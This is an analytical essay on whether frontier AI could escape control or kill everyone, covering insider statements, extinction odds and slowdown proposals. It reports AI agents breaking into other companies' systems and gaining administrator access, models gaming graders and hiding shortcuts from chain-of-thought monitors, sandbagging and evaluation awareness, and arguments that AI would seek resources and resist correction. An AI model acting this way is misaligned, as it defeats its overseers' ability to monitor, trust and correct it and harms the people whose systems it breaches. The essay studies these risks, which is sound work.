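Frontier models write out their reasoning before they act, and labs read it to catch cheating. Training can easily make this check less reliable. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google penalized shortcuts and mistakenly applied the penalty to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone reading only the written reasoning would have thought the training was working better than it was.

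This could happen without the model planning any deception, because it lost points for writing about a shortcut but kept the reward if it took the shortcut without mentioning it. Google cites the episode as an example of why it does not penalize what models write in their reasoning.

This is good evidence that training can produce behavior developers did not want and also make it harder to see. It is much weaker evidence that training can produce an unintended aim, because a shortcut ends with the task, whereas the extinction argument requires a system that pursues its own aim across many tasks and over a long time. July's break-in came closer, since the agents kept at it for days, but they were still trying to get the answers to a test that OpenAI had set them. More reassuringly, Dragan and Popa also report that Gemini 4 Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests Google had designed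 to elicit sabotage, though in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading.

How reassuring that is depends on whether the model could tell it was being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. Coxon worried that a model might behave well only in tests. A model might also deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous skills to look less capable than it is. Google's safety report for Argon considers both possibilities in its assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

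The problem has already complicated at least one outside review. In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage its work, and thought the report generally presented its evidence clearly. According to PulseAugur, a site that publishes machine-written summaries, METR's main disagreements were concerns that evaluation awareness might weaken Anthropic's assessment of the model's alignment and that some misaligned behavior might have gone undetected. According to the same summary, METR still agreed that the risk of sabotage was low.

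Anthropic backed away from its first explanation of its own models' break-ins. Even with a full record of what a model wrote and did, the company could not say with confidence what the model had thought was happening. Working out a model's long-term aims, if it has any, is even harder.

Better training will fix some of this. Paul Christiano, who led alignment at OpenAI and recently joined its board, helped invent the method of training AI on human feedback. He expects better graders and fixes for reward hacking to help for the next few generations of models (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He is less hopeful about later models, and thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence.

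### It gains resources and resists correction

An AI system would find almost any long-term aim easier to achieve with more money, computers and access, and much harder once somebody had shut it down or changed its aim. A system that plans well enough would therefore tend to seek resources and resist being switched off or corrected whatever its aim, even if it did not hate people or fear death.

July's break-in fits the first half of this argument. Agents that were looking for test answers gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster because access was useful. There is less evidence for the second half. In reruns, the Anthropic model that had uploaded a malicious package mostly stopped, but only after researchers told it outright that the internet was real.

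Christiano argues that correction could fail even if the AI didn't resist it. If a lab built a very powerful system and held it back for safety, he thinks there is a good chance that the system, or the techniques for building it, would leak or be stolen. Whoever had it next might be less careful. He also doubts that the people assessing the risks would notice a problem in time. OpenAI was slow to grasp what one of its own teams had seen in May, which gives his doubt some support.

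People could stop an AI system by cutting the power to its data center, but only if they realized they needed to, the system had not already copied itself elsewhere, and the company was prepared to stop its most valuable project while rivals carried on. Current models probably could not keep themselves running for long against a determined effort to remove them. The argument is about later systems. Christiano thinks that even one trained entirely inside a data center could have abilities that left people with very little chance of controlling it.

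No present experiment can show how such a system would behave. Researchers can give today's models a chance to disable a monitor or copy themselves, and see what they do. But a model that could not win a real conflict may behave very differently from one that could. Researchers also have to fake the opportunity to keep the test safe, and a more capable model is more likely to notice that it is fake. These experiments are worth doing because they can find dangerous tendencies, but they cannot establish that a future system will be safe when it has a real chance to take over.

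### It has the means and a reason to kill

Losing control of AI is different from being killed by it, and Kokotajlo drew this distinction when Patel introduced him in their interview as someone who thinks AI is likely to kill everyone within a few years. Kokotajlo said that misaligned AIs will probably be "running the show" in a couple of years unless the companies slow down substantially, but he does not think that we will probably all be dead by then.

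To cause extinction, the AI would need both a reason and the means. The usual suggestion is that people would be in its way. They might try to switch it off or build a rival to it, and they use land and energy that it could put to other purposes. As for the means, the labs already test their models for the relevant skills, and Google's report on Argon includes a long assessment of whether the model could help somebody make chemical or biological weapons. But that assessment mainly concerns people who misuse a model, and they can do the physical work themselves. An AI acting alone would have to find people or machines to do it.

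An AI that killed everyone would also have to keep itself running afterwards. Computers depend on power stations, chip factories and the many people who maintain them. Erdil predicts that in 2027 AI will be able to control robots well enough to fold laundry at roughly human speed. If that is about right, robots will still be a long way from running a chip factory in 2028. An AI that killed everyone that year would soon lose its own hardware, so it would do better to keep people alive and working.

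One reply is that a superintelligence might design much better robots and get people to build them before anyone saw the danger. Another is that it might have an aim that did not require it to survive for long. Both are possible, but they assume abilities or motives that nobody has observed, whereas the earlier steps have at least some support in the behavior of existing models.

The AI might also care about people. Erdil and Kokotajlo disagreed about how well future systems would treat humanity and how much it matters that today's systems mostly seem nice. Patel describes this as another important crux. A system with enormous resources could spare humanity while giving up very little, so even slight concern for people might be enough. But training that gave the AI a distorted version of what its developers wanted could also distort its concern for people, who might then survive in conditions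 they would never have chosen.

The step from losing control of AI to everyone dying is the weakest in the argument. It has the least evidence behind it, and even a hostile system would have decent reasons to hold back, at least for some years. This matters a good deal for Coxon's warning about AI killing everyone by the end of the decade, but less for the case for caution, because a permanent loss of control would be a disaster even if everyone survived.

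### How soon it could happen

The shortest timelines assume that the speedup compounds. Cotra calculates that naively extrapolating METR's findings at Anthropic gives superintelligence within a year. Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI will fully automate AI research in 2027, though he says it could be 2028 or 2029. Christiano puts the chance of superintelligence within one year at about one in three if nobody slows down. He puts the risk of an AI takeover in that year closer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers go ahead at full speed.

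Patel expects superintelligence by 2030, close to Coxon's date. One reader asked whether Patel had a real job that involved using AI every day, because the reader did and was seeing nothing of the kind. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) accepts part of the complaint. He has argued for a year and a half that models are less productive because they lack basic learning abilities, and he thinks it naive to conclude that a system like GPT-6 can automate all white-collar work. His forecast therefore depends on models overcoming their current limits.

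Erdil expects full automation much later, with a median date of 2040. He and Kokotajlo disagree mainly about the software-only singularity, the idea that AI could improve itself enormously by making better use of a fixed supply of computers and data. In an extreme version, ten years of progress would happen in about six months. Erdil thinks the evidence supports only a 10 to 20% chance of this in the next three years, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%.

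Cotra's simple model helps show what they disagree about. If labor and computers matter equally and the supply of computers stays the same, a hundredfold increase in AI labor makes algorithms improve only ten times as fast. Ideas also keep getting harder to find. The process takes off only if each improvement adds enough labor to make up for these limits. METR saw no strong diminishing returns at Anthropic up to October 2026, which somewhat supports Kokotajlo's view. But that evidence covers one year at one company, and the process would have to continue through many more rounds of improvement. Anthropic also redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks.

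Erdil's position still gives reason to take the problem seriously. Patel reports that the two men agreed their probabilities, which differ by a factor of roughly three to five, were not hugely different and that either one calls for a serious plan. An intelligence explosion would cover at most the first two steps of the chain. People can disagree just as much about the other three, none of which has an equivalent of METR's chart. Someone who gives each of those three an 80% chance gets 51% for all of them together, while someone who gives each 50% gets 13%.

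## Do the people building AI believe it could kill everyone?

Many of them do. After Coxon's post, researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including some in senior jobs, agreed under their own names that AI could kill everyone. But nobody has shown that most people at the frontier labs think so, and hardly anyone who agreed with Coxon repeated his date. Some press counts of his supporters were too high because they included people who had voiced a different worry.

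### What Anthropic's researchers endorsed

Hubinger gave the strongest endorsement. He wrote that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". Speaking only for himself, he put the chance above 10% within the next decade. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and was not clearly on track to find one.

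Hubinger then wrote that the risk from present models is low, and that he was worried about a superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, which he said was happening faster than Anthropic had thought. Much of the coverage left out this remark, which appears in Fox Business' *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*. He did not repeat Coxon's charge that the company was behaving irresponsibly, and his phrase "trying its best" reads like mild disagreement with it.

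Samuel Marks, who leads a team at Anthropic that works on overseeing AI systems, posted a longer reply in a personal capacity. Marks wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction "or similarly bad outcomes", and that this could happen in the next few years. That timeline is closer to Coxon's date than to Hubinger's decade, but Marks included outcomes other than extinction, which might cover a permanent loss of control that left people alive.

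Marks also wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". If that is true, it supports Coxon's claim that executives are more frightened than they sound, since senior people have the most reason to be careful about what they say. But Marks gave no figures, and there is another possible explanation. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over safety, so its longest-serving people may have been the most worried from the start, rather than becoming more worried because of what they learned as they were promoted.

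Marks said a little more than Hubinger about the missing plan. He wrote that existing methods can "nudge" AIs towards better behavior, but that none can robustly align them. To the extent that there is a plan, it is to make AIs good enough at alignment training to align their successors better than people can align today's models. This might work, but a flaw that one generation fails to detect in itself could pass to the next.

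*Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes the safety researcher Joe Benton calling Coxon's account "broadly accurate", which supports the general picture but leaves unclear which details Benton would have changed. Drake Thomas, who works on AI safety at Anthropic, wrote that he would give up his equity for a 1% better chance of getting through this alive, and expected that many colleagues would too. What people would give up to avoid a danger is a better guide to their beliefs than a number in a post, although Thomas has not had to make that trade.

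### "Within the next decade" and "by the end of the decade"

Coxon's deadline was the end of the decade, which could mean the end of 2029 or of 2030. Hubinger's was September 2036. Hubinger's figure can be converted to Coxon's deadline by assuming that it was exactly 10% over ten years and that the risk was the same every year. The chance of surviving *t* years would then be 0.9^(*t*/10). The end of 2029 is about 3.3 years after Coxon's post, so the risk by then would be 1 − 0.9^0.33, or about 3.4%. The end of 2030 is about 4.3 years after the post, so the risk by then would be about 4.4%.

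Either figure is high enough to justify the word "could", so Hubinger's estimate is consistent with Coxon's sentence. But quoting the estimate as a 10% chance of extinction by 2030 more than doubles it.

Hubinger's reasoning, however, implies that the risk is not spread evenly over time. If present models pose little risk and the danger comes from a superintelligence that does not exist yet, the risk stays low until one appears and then rises sharply. If most of the danger falls in the two years after a superintelligence appears, most of the 10% comes before the end of 2030 if it appears in 2028, but almost none does if it appears in 2032.

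Someone unsure when superintelligence will arrive has to average over the possible dates. To use invented numbers, a person might think that a superintelligence would have a 12.5% chance of killing everyone, and that there is an 80% chance of it arriving early enough to do so by September 2036. Multiplied together, these give a 10% risk by that date. If the same person sees a 50% chance of it arriving early enough to do so by the end of 2030, the risk by then is about 6%. If they see only a 10% chance, the risk is about 1%. Hubinger's reply gave no date for superintelligence, so we can't work out his own figure for the end of the decade. But he said that self-improvement was going faster than expected, which suggests that he would put more of the risk early than he once did.

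### Who agreed at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

On 10 September the Chinese site Huxiu published *多位AI研究人员警告人工智能可能带来灭绝风险* (2026) ("Several AI researchers warn that AI may bring a risk of extinction"), a kind of list that was widely repeated. It counted seven insiders in four days, including Coxon, and summarized the other six as supporting his warning about extinction, but their statements vary much more than that.

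Besides Hubinger and Marks, the clearest support came from Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June. Turner wrote that Coxon was right, that many researchers think the systems they are building could kill everyone on Earth, and that working out how to prevent this had in effect been his job. Jason Wolfe, a researcher at OpenAI, did not know how likely total extinction was, but he saw many ways AI could cause disaster. He found the pace frightening and thought humanity would be very lucky to avoid all the bad outcomes.

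The remaining two do not belong on a list about extinction. Jonathan Schwarz wrote that he had left DeepMind after seven years because of the power concentrated in the labs. That serious worry is about what people might do with AI, and it would apply even if AI systems always followed instructions. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published his statement two days before Coxon resigned and did not mention extinction.

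Zeteo, a news outlet, compiled its own list of nine, which added Anna Wang at Anthropic, Marcus Williams, who works on safety oversight at OpenAI, and Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and DeepMind. It also included one current DeepMind researcher, Andreas Kirsch, who seems to have expected the post to get him "into (more) trouble". Little public support came from DeepMind compared with Anthropic, and most of it was from former staff. That could mean DeepMind's staff are less worried, or less free to say so.

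Other people at OpenAI expressed concern without going as far as Coxon. Hours before Coxon's thread, Aidan Clark, a vice president of research, wrote that for the first time he was asking himself "if things are moving too fast", and that he wasn't sure. Dean Ball, the company's head of strategic futures, described AI agents that could earn money, buy their own computing power and spread across networks. Ball considered a real loss of control "entirely possible if we do not act", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). A person could share either man's concern and still think extinction very unlikely.

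### Pachocki's essay and Coxon's view of OpenAI

Coxon complained that many people at OpenAI had not "internalised" the stakes. Two days earlier, the company's chief scientist had written in *An Alien Mind* that an all-out race looks absurd to anyone who "internalizes the seriousness of the stakes" (Pachocki, 2026).

Pachocki dates his concern to a night in mid-2023, when an internal project called RLSlow produced the first convincing evidence that OpenAI could scale up the training of reasoning models. He and a colleague spent that night at the office trying to absorb the idea that they would live to see machines meaningfully smarter than themselves. By September 2026 he strongly expected, based on internal results, that the pace of progress would continue into recursive self-improvement.

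In explaining what worries him, he separates goal alignment (whether an AI tries to accomplish the goal people set it) from value alignment (whether it holds to good principles when its instructions conflict or its situation is unfamiliar). July's break-in illustrates the difference. Training had given the agents some limits but not the general principle, so they kept to a rule against manipulating people but did other things that went against the spirit of what OpenAI had taught them in other settings.

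OpenAI's main way of checking for such failures is to monitor a model's written reasoning, known as its chain of thought. Pachocki reports that this method is becoming less reliable. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, which OpenAI often has to supervise, and this makes it harder to separate the reasoning it leaves alone from the output it corrects. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing any. But he also says that GPT-6 Astra is significantly better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol.

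He concludes that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed "for much longer". He writes about keeping humans in control of the future, but never mentions extinction or gives a probability of disaster. Loss of control may be what he fears most, or he may be choosing his words to sound sensible, as Coxon said senior people do. The essay would probably look much the same in either case, so it is poor evidence of what Pachocki thinks in private.

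It doesn't refute Coxon's remark about OpenAI either, because Coxon was describing "many people" there and Pachocki is one person. But the leaders of Coxon's two employers, at least, may think more alike than he suggested. Pachocki says OpenAI directs its research towards recursive self-improvement because he sees no other way to stay at the frontier, even though he is not sure that speeding up is the right thing for researchers to do collectively. He understands the stakes and carries on because of the race, which is how Coxon described Anthropic.

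It is harder to tell what less senior employees at OpenAI believe. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety and alignment employees whom the company fired, write in their open letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that their dismissal left former colleagues afraid to speak. If they are right, public statements by OpenAI employees after the firings will understate the concern there.

### How widely people share the belief

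Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026) quotes a researcher who had recently left a leading AI company and told CNN that "a majority would say there's some chance of it killing everyone". It also repeats CNN's report that dozens of people in the industry had publicly supported Coxon. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects and thinks extinction too unlikely to be worth discussing, estimates that a "substantial group" of lab employees, though perhaps not a majority, hold views similar to Coxon's.

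Both could be right, since a researcher who privately gives extinction a 0.5% chance would belong to the first group but probably not the second.

Dozens of supporters is also a small number for an industry of this size. Forty people would be only 2% of the staff at a company of 2,000, but their posts could still fill a week of news coverage. "Pacing the Frontier" has many more signatories, 394 of them from OpenAI according to Korbak and colleagues, but people could sign it without thinking extinction at all likely. We would learn much more from an anonymous poll of lab employees on the probability of extinction by a stated date.

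In 2022 the research group AI Impacts asked machine learning researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The median answer was 5%, and it rose to 10% when the question specified that people had been unable to control advanced AI, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*. These answers are inconsistent, because a disaster caused by loss of control is one kind of disaster caused by AI and cannot be more likely than all the kinds combined. The more specific question probably made the outcome easier to imagine. Since a change of wording doubled the result, none of these figures should be treated as precise.

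AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2023, with 2,778 people who had published in leading AI venues. The median estimate for the same outcome within 100 years was again 5%, but the mean was about 14%, which indicates that a minority gave very high answers. Huxiu also cites this survey's findings that 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction and that 70% wanted safety research to get more priority.

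The 2022 survey question had no deadline and also covered outcomes in which people survive, so the similarity Nolan notes between its 10% and Hubinger's figure is misleading. The 2023 question had a deadline of a century, and its 5%, spread evenly, is about 0.5% per decade. Hubinger's estimate is at least twenty times that. Some of the gap may come from three more years of rapid progress, and some from the difference between Hubinger and a typical researcher.

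AI Impacts ran both surveys before AI agents broke into other companies' systems and before METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, so they don't measure what researchers believe now. They also covered the whole field, whereas Coxon was writing about the people he had worked with. People interested in the subject may have been more likely to answer, too. But the surveys do show that many researchers took the risk of extinction seriously years before Coxon's post, which makes it hard to explain the belief as a sales pitch for the stock-market listings of 2026.

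### The odds that well-known people have given

Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) collected several of the best-known estimates. People often quote them side by side, but they measure different things.

| Source of the estimate | Probability | Outcome | Deadline reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Above 10% | AI kills all humans | Within a decade |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10–20% | AI causes human extinction | None |
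| Elon Musk | Up to 20% | AI causes human extinction | None |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | None |
| AI Impacts survey, 2022 (median) | 5% | Extinction or similar disempowerment | None |
| AI Impacts survey, 2023 (median) | 5% | Extinction or similar disempowerment | Within 100 years |

Only Hubinger's estimate is specifically for extinction and has a deadline close to Coxon's. Amodei's is the highest, but it includes terrible outcomes that wouldn't kill everyone.

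Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research helped make modern AI possible, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the risks. The day after Coxon's post, he told the BBC's *Newsnight* that 10% seemed a "not unreasonable" estimate of the risk of extinction, according to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*. He is the best-known supporter of such a figure outside the labs. He had already been giving odds of 10 to 20%, so his comment showed that he hadn't changed his mind but added little to the evidence.

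Christiano joined OpenAI's board and its safety committee on 9 September, so he is harder to class as an outsider. He wrote that if people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, he expects them to lose control of it permanently, and that "most people could die" as a result. He was much more tentative about the deaths than about the loss of control, and "most people" is not extinction, so his position supports the case for alarm better than it supports Coxon's exact words.

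Other experts disagree. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher who takes cyberattacks and disinformation seriously, said he knew of no realistic scenario in which AI would kill all humans. According to The Next Web, many serious researchers put the risk far below Hubinger's figure, and some put it at effectively zero because they think the field is not heading for the jump in capabilities that he fears.

### Whether the belief is evidence of the danger

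People at the labs know things that outsiders don't, because they see models before release and know which safety methods have failed. Axios reported that its journalists had talked with dozens of people inside these companies over several months and found them increasingly "spooked". It argued that ignoring people with that kind of access would be reckless. Many of them also have a good forecasting record. Lambert, who rejects their conclusion, grants that they bet on AI early and have forecast its progress better than he would have.

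He doesn't think this makes them right about what comes next. Lambert thinks those who predict runaway self-improvement underestimate how much building a model still depends on people, and how weak models remain at intuition and creativity. He also says the labs, Anthropic especially, have a "religious energy" that makes out-of-touch views come to seem normal. Somebody who hears about extinction at work and at parties may grow more certain without learning anything new. Lambert attributes this impression to friends outside OpenAI and Anthropic, so it isn't strong evidence, but the effect he describes is common enough in close-knit groups.

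Self-selection makes the public statements harder to interpret. Hubinger, Marks, Benton and Thomas all work on safety, and people who think AI might kill everyone are more likely than others to choose that work. Those who thought Coxon was talking nonsense had less reason to post, particularly if it meant contradicting colleagues. There can also be a bias in the other direction, because some of the most frightened people never join a frontier lab, or leave, and employees with valuable shares have a reason to convince themselves that the danger is smaller. It is hard to say which effect is larger, though the first probably was among people who posted that week.

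The endorsements were not independent of one another, either. Lichtenberg describes what Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which a belief seems more plausible each time somebody repeats it, even without new evidence. Once Hubinger had replied, the next person found it easier to reply too. Twenty researchers who have read the same internal reports and heard the same arguments may provide little more evidence than one researcher would.

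People with different training can disagree with Hubinger about what the same break-ins suggest about the future. Artem Dinaburg, chief research scientist at the security company Trail of Bits, told Hall in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* that the incidents so far "have generally been security incidents". He would start with better security practices, though he also said alignment looks much harder to work on than his own field.

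Axios points out that when people inside a lab give a 10% chance of doom, they can mean that they are extremely uncertain about a technology with no precedent. Hubinger can't estimate the risk from superintelligence using records of past cases, as an engineer can for a bridge failure, so somebody with the same information could reasonably have said 2% or 30%.

The insiders' belief also deserves more weight on some parts of the argument than on others. They are well placed to judge how fast models are improving and whether anyone can reliably align them, and several of the people responsible for alignment say they can't yet do it, which is worrying. But whether an AI that had escaped control would then kill everyone depends partly on robots, disease, power stations and supply chains, and training language models gives people no special knowledge of those.

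## Who backed a slowdown, who opposed it, and what did each mean?

People who fear AI don't all support a ban on superintelligence, and those who do may have different reasons. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, supports a ban and thinks the current path most likely ends in "an existential catastrophe for humanity," as quoted in Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders, who proposed the ban, also worries about democracy, the financial system and a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl. Dario Amodei of Anthropic fears losing control of AI too, but he opposes even a pause.

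The table runs roughly from the mildest measure to the strictest.

| Person | Claim endorsed | Measure backed |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen Huang, Nvidia | Safety is an engineering problem | No new laws; a company pauses if it loses confidence in a product |
| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | Competition and liability already push labs towards safety | Each company acts by itself |
| Donald Trump | The US must win the race to superintelligence | A voluntary accord on audits and controls |
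| Chris Lehane, OpenAI | Frontier AI needs better standards | Voluntary standards shared by the labs |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | AI is outrunning the work of making it safe | Outside evaluators in every lab, then limits on pace, but no halt |
| Elon Musk, xAI, and Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Amodei is right to call for a slower pace | A slower pace; for Hassabis, a pause if everyone else paused |
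| Yoshua Bengio, AI researcher, and Steve Bannon, former White House strategist | The industry cannot police itself | Oversight from outside the industry |
| Geoffrey Hinton, AI researcher | A 10% risk of extinction is a reasonable estimate | Action by Congress within a year |
| Jacob Coxon, formerly of Anthropic | AI could escape control within a couple of years | A joint slowdown, perhaps with a temporary ban |
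| Bernie Sanders, US senator | Coxon's concerns are justified | A pause on advanced AI and a permanent ban on superintelligence |

### Leaving it to the companies

Huang runs Nvidia, which makes the chips that most labs use to train their models. On 15 September he told Salesforce's Dreamforce conference, "We don't need new laws or regulations." *Sam Altman says world should trust AI firms to keep technology safe* (Martin, 2026) reports that Huang thought companies should decide when to release a new model. He called safety an "engineering problem" and said that choosing between fast innovation and safe products was a "false choice". He also said a company that loses confidence in a product should "take a pause".

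Huang doesn't object to pausing, but he wants the people who know the product best to decide. There is a good case for this. The July break-in had technical causes, and OpenAI responded with technical fixes, such as stronger isolation and more monitoring. Legislators could hardly have specified those fixes in advance, and a law based on one summer's failures might do little to prevent different ones. OpenAI also paused some of its training that summer, although no law required it.

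His rule only works if the company notices the problem, and Hugging Face detected the July intrusion before OpenAI did. Even if safety is an engineering problem, it may still need legal regulation. Aircraft safety is an engineering problem too, and an airline can't fly a new type of plane until a regulator has certified it.

Zuckerberg gave a more specific reason for trusting the companies. In a post on X, he wrote that any lab that neglects alignment "will fall behind", presumably because customers want AI that does what they ask. He added that labs "face significant liability if their models cause harm". Liability has an advantage over regulation because no official has to predict what will go wrong. The company that knows most about the risk also expects to pay for the damage.

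But if AI killed everyone, nobody would be left to sue, and even after a smaller disaster, a company can't pay out more than it owns. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company worth $500 billion runs a project with a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, but the company can expect to pay at most 1% of $500 billion, or $5 billion. Liability therefore gives it a reason to spend up to $5 billion on removing the risk, even though removing it is worth up to $100 billion to society.

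Zuckerberg's argument is stronger for harms that a company could survive paying for, such as a break-in at another firm, but even there the record is mixed. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders says in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have all acknowledged that their AI hacked into other companies' systems. All three already had the incentives Zuckerberg describes.

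According to Martin, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark warned that leaving the sector unregulated means "rolling dice with immense risks". Two months later, his colleague Amodei criticized people who compare building AI to rolling dice. He objected to the idea that the odds are fixed, since he thinks careful developers and sensible rules can improve them. Clark was talking about an industry without such rules, so the two men probably don't disagree.

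### The White House position

At the UN General Assembly in September, President Trump repeated his opposition to a "globalist scheme to control" AI. He said that whoever wins superintelligence "wins" and that the United States was ahead of China "by a lot", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

If the first country to build superintelligence gains a lasting advantage, the United States could lose a great deal by slowing down. A slowdown that China ignored might leave the danger of extinction about the same while giving the Chinese government enormous power. People can dislike how Trump puts this point and still take it seriously, as Amodei does.

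The argument holds, however, only if the winner can control what it has built. If an American lab built a superintelligence and lost control of it, the United States would have gained nothing by being first. The weight given to the race should therefore depend on how likely alignment is to work if AI development continues at full speed. Several of the people responsible for alignment at Anthropic say they don't yet have a plan for superintelligence.

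On 29 September Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump prefers the term "super intelligence" because he says "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. No court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding", according to *Trump signs "morally binding" agreement on Super Intelligence with tech czars* (webindia123, 2026).

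*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarized the terms for the companies as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." On those terms, the accord was a safety measure but not a slowdown, because a company could pass every audit and still train its next model as fast as its chips allowed. But Trump had at least accepted that outsiders should check the companies' work, and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering turning the commitments into binding rules. The White House also agreed to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, so it objected to global control but not to all cooperation.

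### The labs' voluntary standards

The labs had begun work on something similar before the accord. In the week of Coxon's resignation, Chris Lehane, an OpenAI executive, said the company was working with other labs, including Anthropic and Google DeepMind, on standards for frontier AI. He described this as "building a voluntary effort now, with or without government support".

At Dreamforce the following week, Amodei said Anthropic was in "a dialogue with the rest of the industry" about better safety standards and checks. He told Marc Benioff, Salesforce's chief executive, that Anthropic should first improve its own practices and invest more in safety, then help organize the industry around common standards. *Dreamforce 2026 showed AI safety is the new big tech battleground* (Kelly, 2026) reports that this discussion took over much of a keynote meant to launch a joint product.

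A shared standard slows a company down only if the company needs time to meet it. A standard that requires good monitoring before a large training run might delay a careless lab by months and a careful one by a few days. Someone could therefore support shared standards without wanting AI to advance more slowly. The labs could all be slowed if they agreed on standards that none of them could meet yet, but a lab under pressure could leave the agreement. In February, Anthropic had withdrawn its own promise to pause.

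### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

Amodei went further on 12 September, four days after Coxon resigned, in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). The essay is 3,800 words long, according to the New York Times, as quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls For AI Slowdown* (2026). Its title echoes the statement that lab employees signed in July. They had asked for the ability to slow down if that ever became necessary, and Amodei said that it had.

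Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. He thought that, if unchecked, this progress could outrun people's ability to understand and control the systems. The second was the Hugging Face incident. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, an equally misaligned but more capable swarm of agents could take over "the entire internet" with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He expected the possible damage to keep growing after that. Such a disaster would still be far short of extinction, so a reader can accept Amodei's case for slowing down without accepting Coxon's extinction warning.

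In 2023, Amodei opposed a pause because he didn't see what researchers would do with the time. He wrote that models were then too weak to seriously deceive or hack people, so studying their alignment was like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. The models of 2026 misbehave in ways that researchers can study. He now thinks that even an extra year or two before AI reaches "critical levels of capability" could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers spend it on alignment.

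If AI would reach those critical levels in 12 months at full speed, the labs would have to advance at half speed on average to gain one extra year, and at a third of full speed to gain two. METR's time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months in November, so at half speed it would double about every seven months. That pace fits Amodei's remark that progress "will still seem fast", but slowing down that much is a much bigger change than adding a few weeks of tests before each release.

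His plan has three steps, which he said need not happen strictly in order:

1. Every frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators, such as METR, continuing access like that of employees. They check whether it keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess the alignment of its models.
2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress".
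3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify that the others are complying.

Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, whatever its competitors did, and asked governments to require the same of them. Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. The evaluators would examine how a company trains its models as well as the finished products. This matters because one OpenAI training run had rewarded agents for probing the systems around them, and an evaluator who saw only the finished model might never have learned why it behaved that way.

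The first step makes promises easier to check, but only the second would slow AI down. Amodei wrote that some useful kinds of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. He was presumably thinking of competition law, which makes it risky for rivals to agree to hold back their products. He also wanted the companies to keep their commercial positions and the United States to keep its lead, two conditions that limit how far the slowdown can go. If the American lead is shorter than the extra year or two he hopes for, he can get that much time only if other countries slow down too.

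He explicitly ruled out halting training. Under his plan, companies would keep building more capable models but take enough time to align and safeguard each one, and outsiders would confirm that they had done so.

### How Amodei's view changed during 2026

In January, Amodei had written in *The Adolescence of Technology* that stopping AI, or "even substantially slowing" it, was "fundamentally untenable". He argued that the method for building powerful AI was too simple to suppress, and that if every company in the democratic countries slowed down, authoritarian countries "would simply keep going". He saw no way to persuade those countries to stop or to enforce an agreement.

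Amodei's claim was about what was possible, and he soon made clear that he wished he were wrong. In February he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did too, according to Sen. Bernie Sanders's office in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*. By June he was worried that governments moved too slowly for the technology, and in *Policy on the AI Exponential* he compared them to Treebeard, the sentient tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello.

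Amodei's September essay reverses part of his January one. He still expected authoritarian countries to be a problem, but he no longer argued that slowing down at home had to wait until that problem was solved. Both reasons he gave for changing his mind concern the danger of going too fast, and neither is evidence that China would be more willing to slow down than it was in January. His answer to his earlier objection seems to be that democracies can give up some speed as long as they stay ahead, which depends on the size of their lead.

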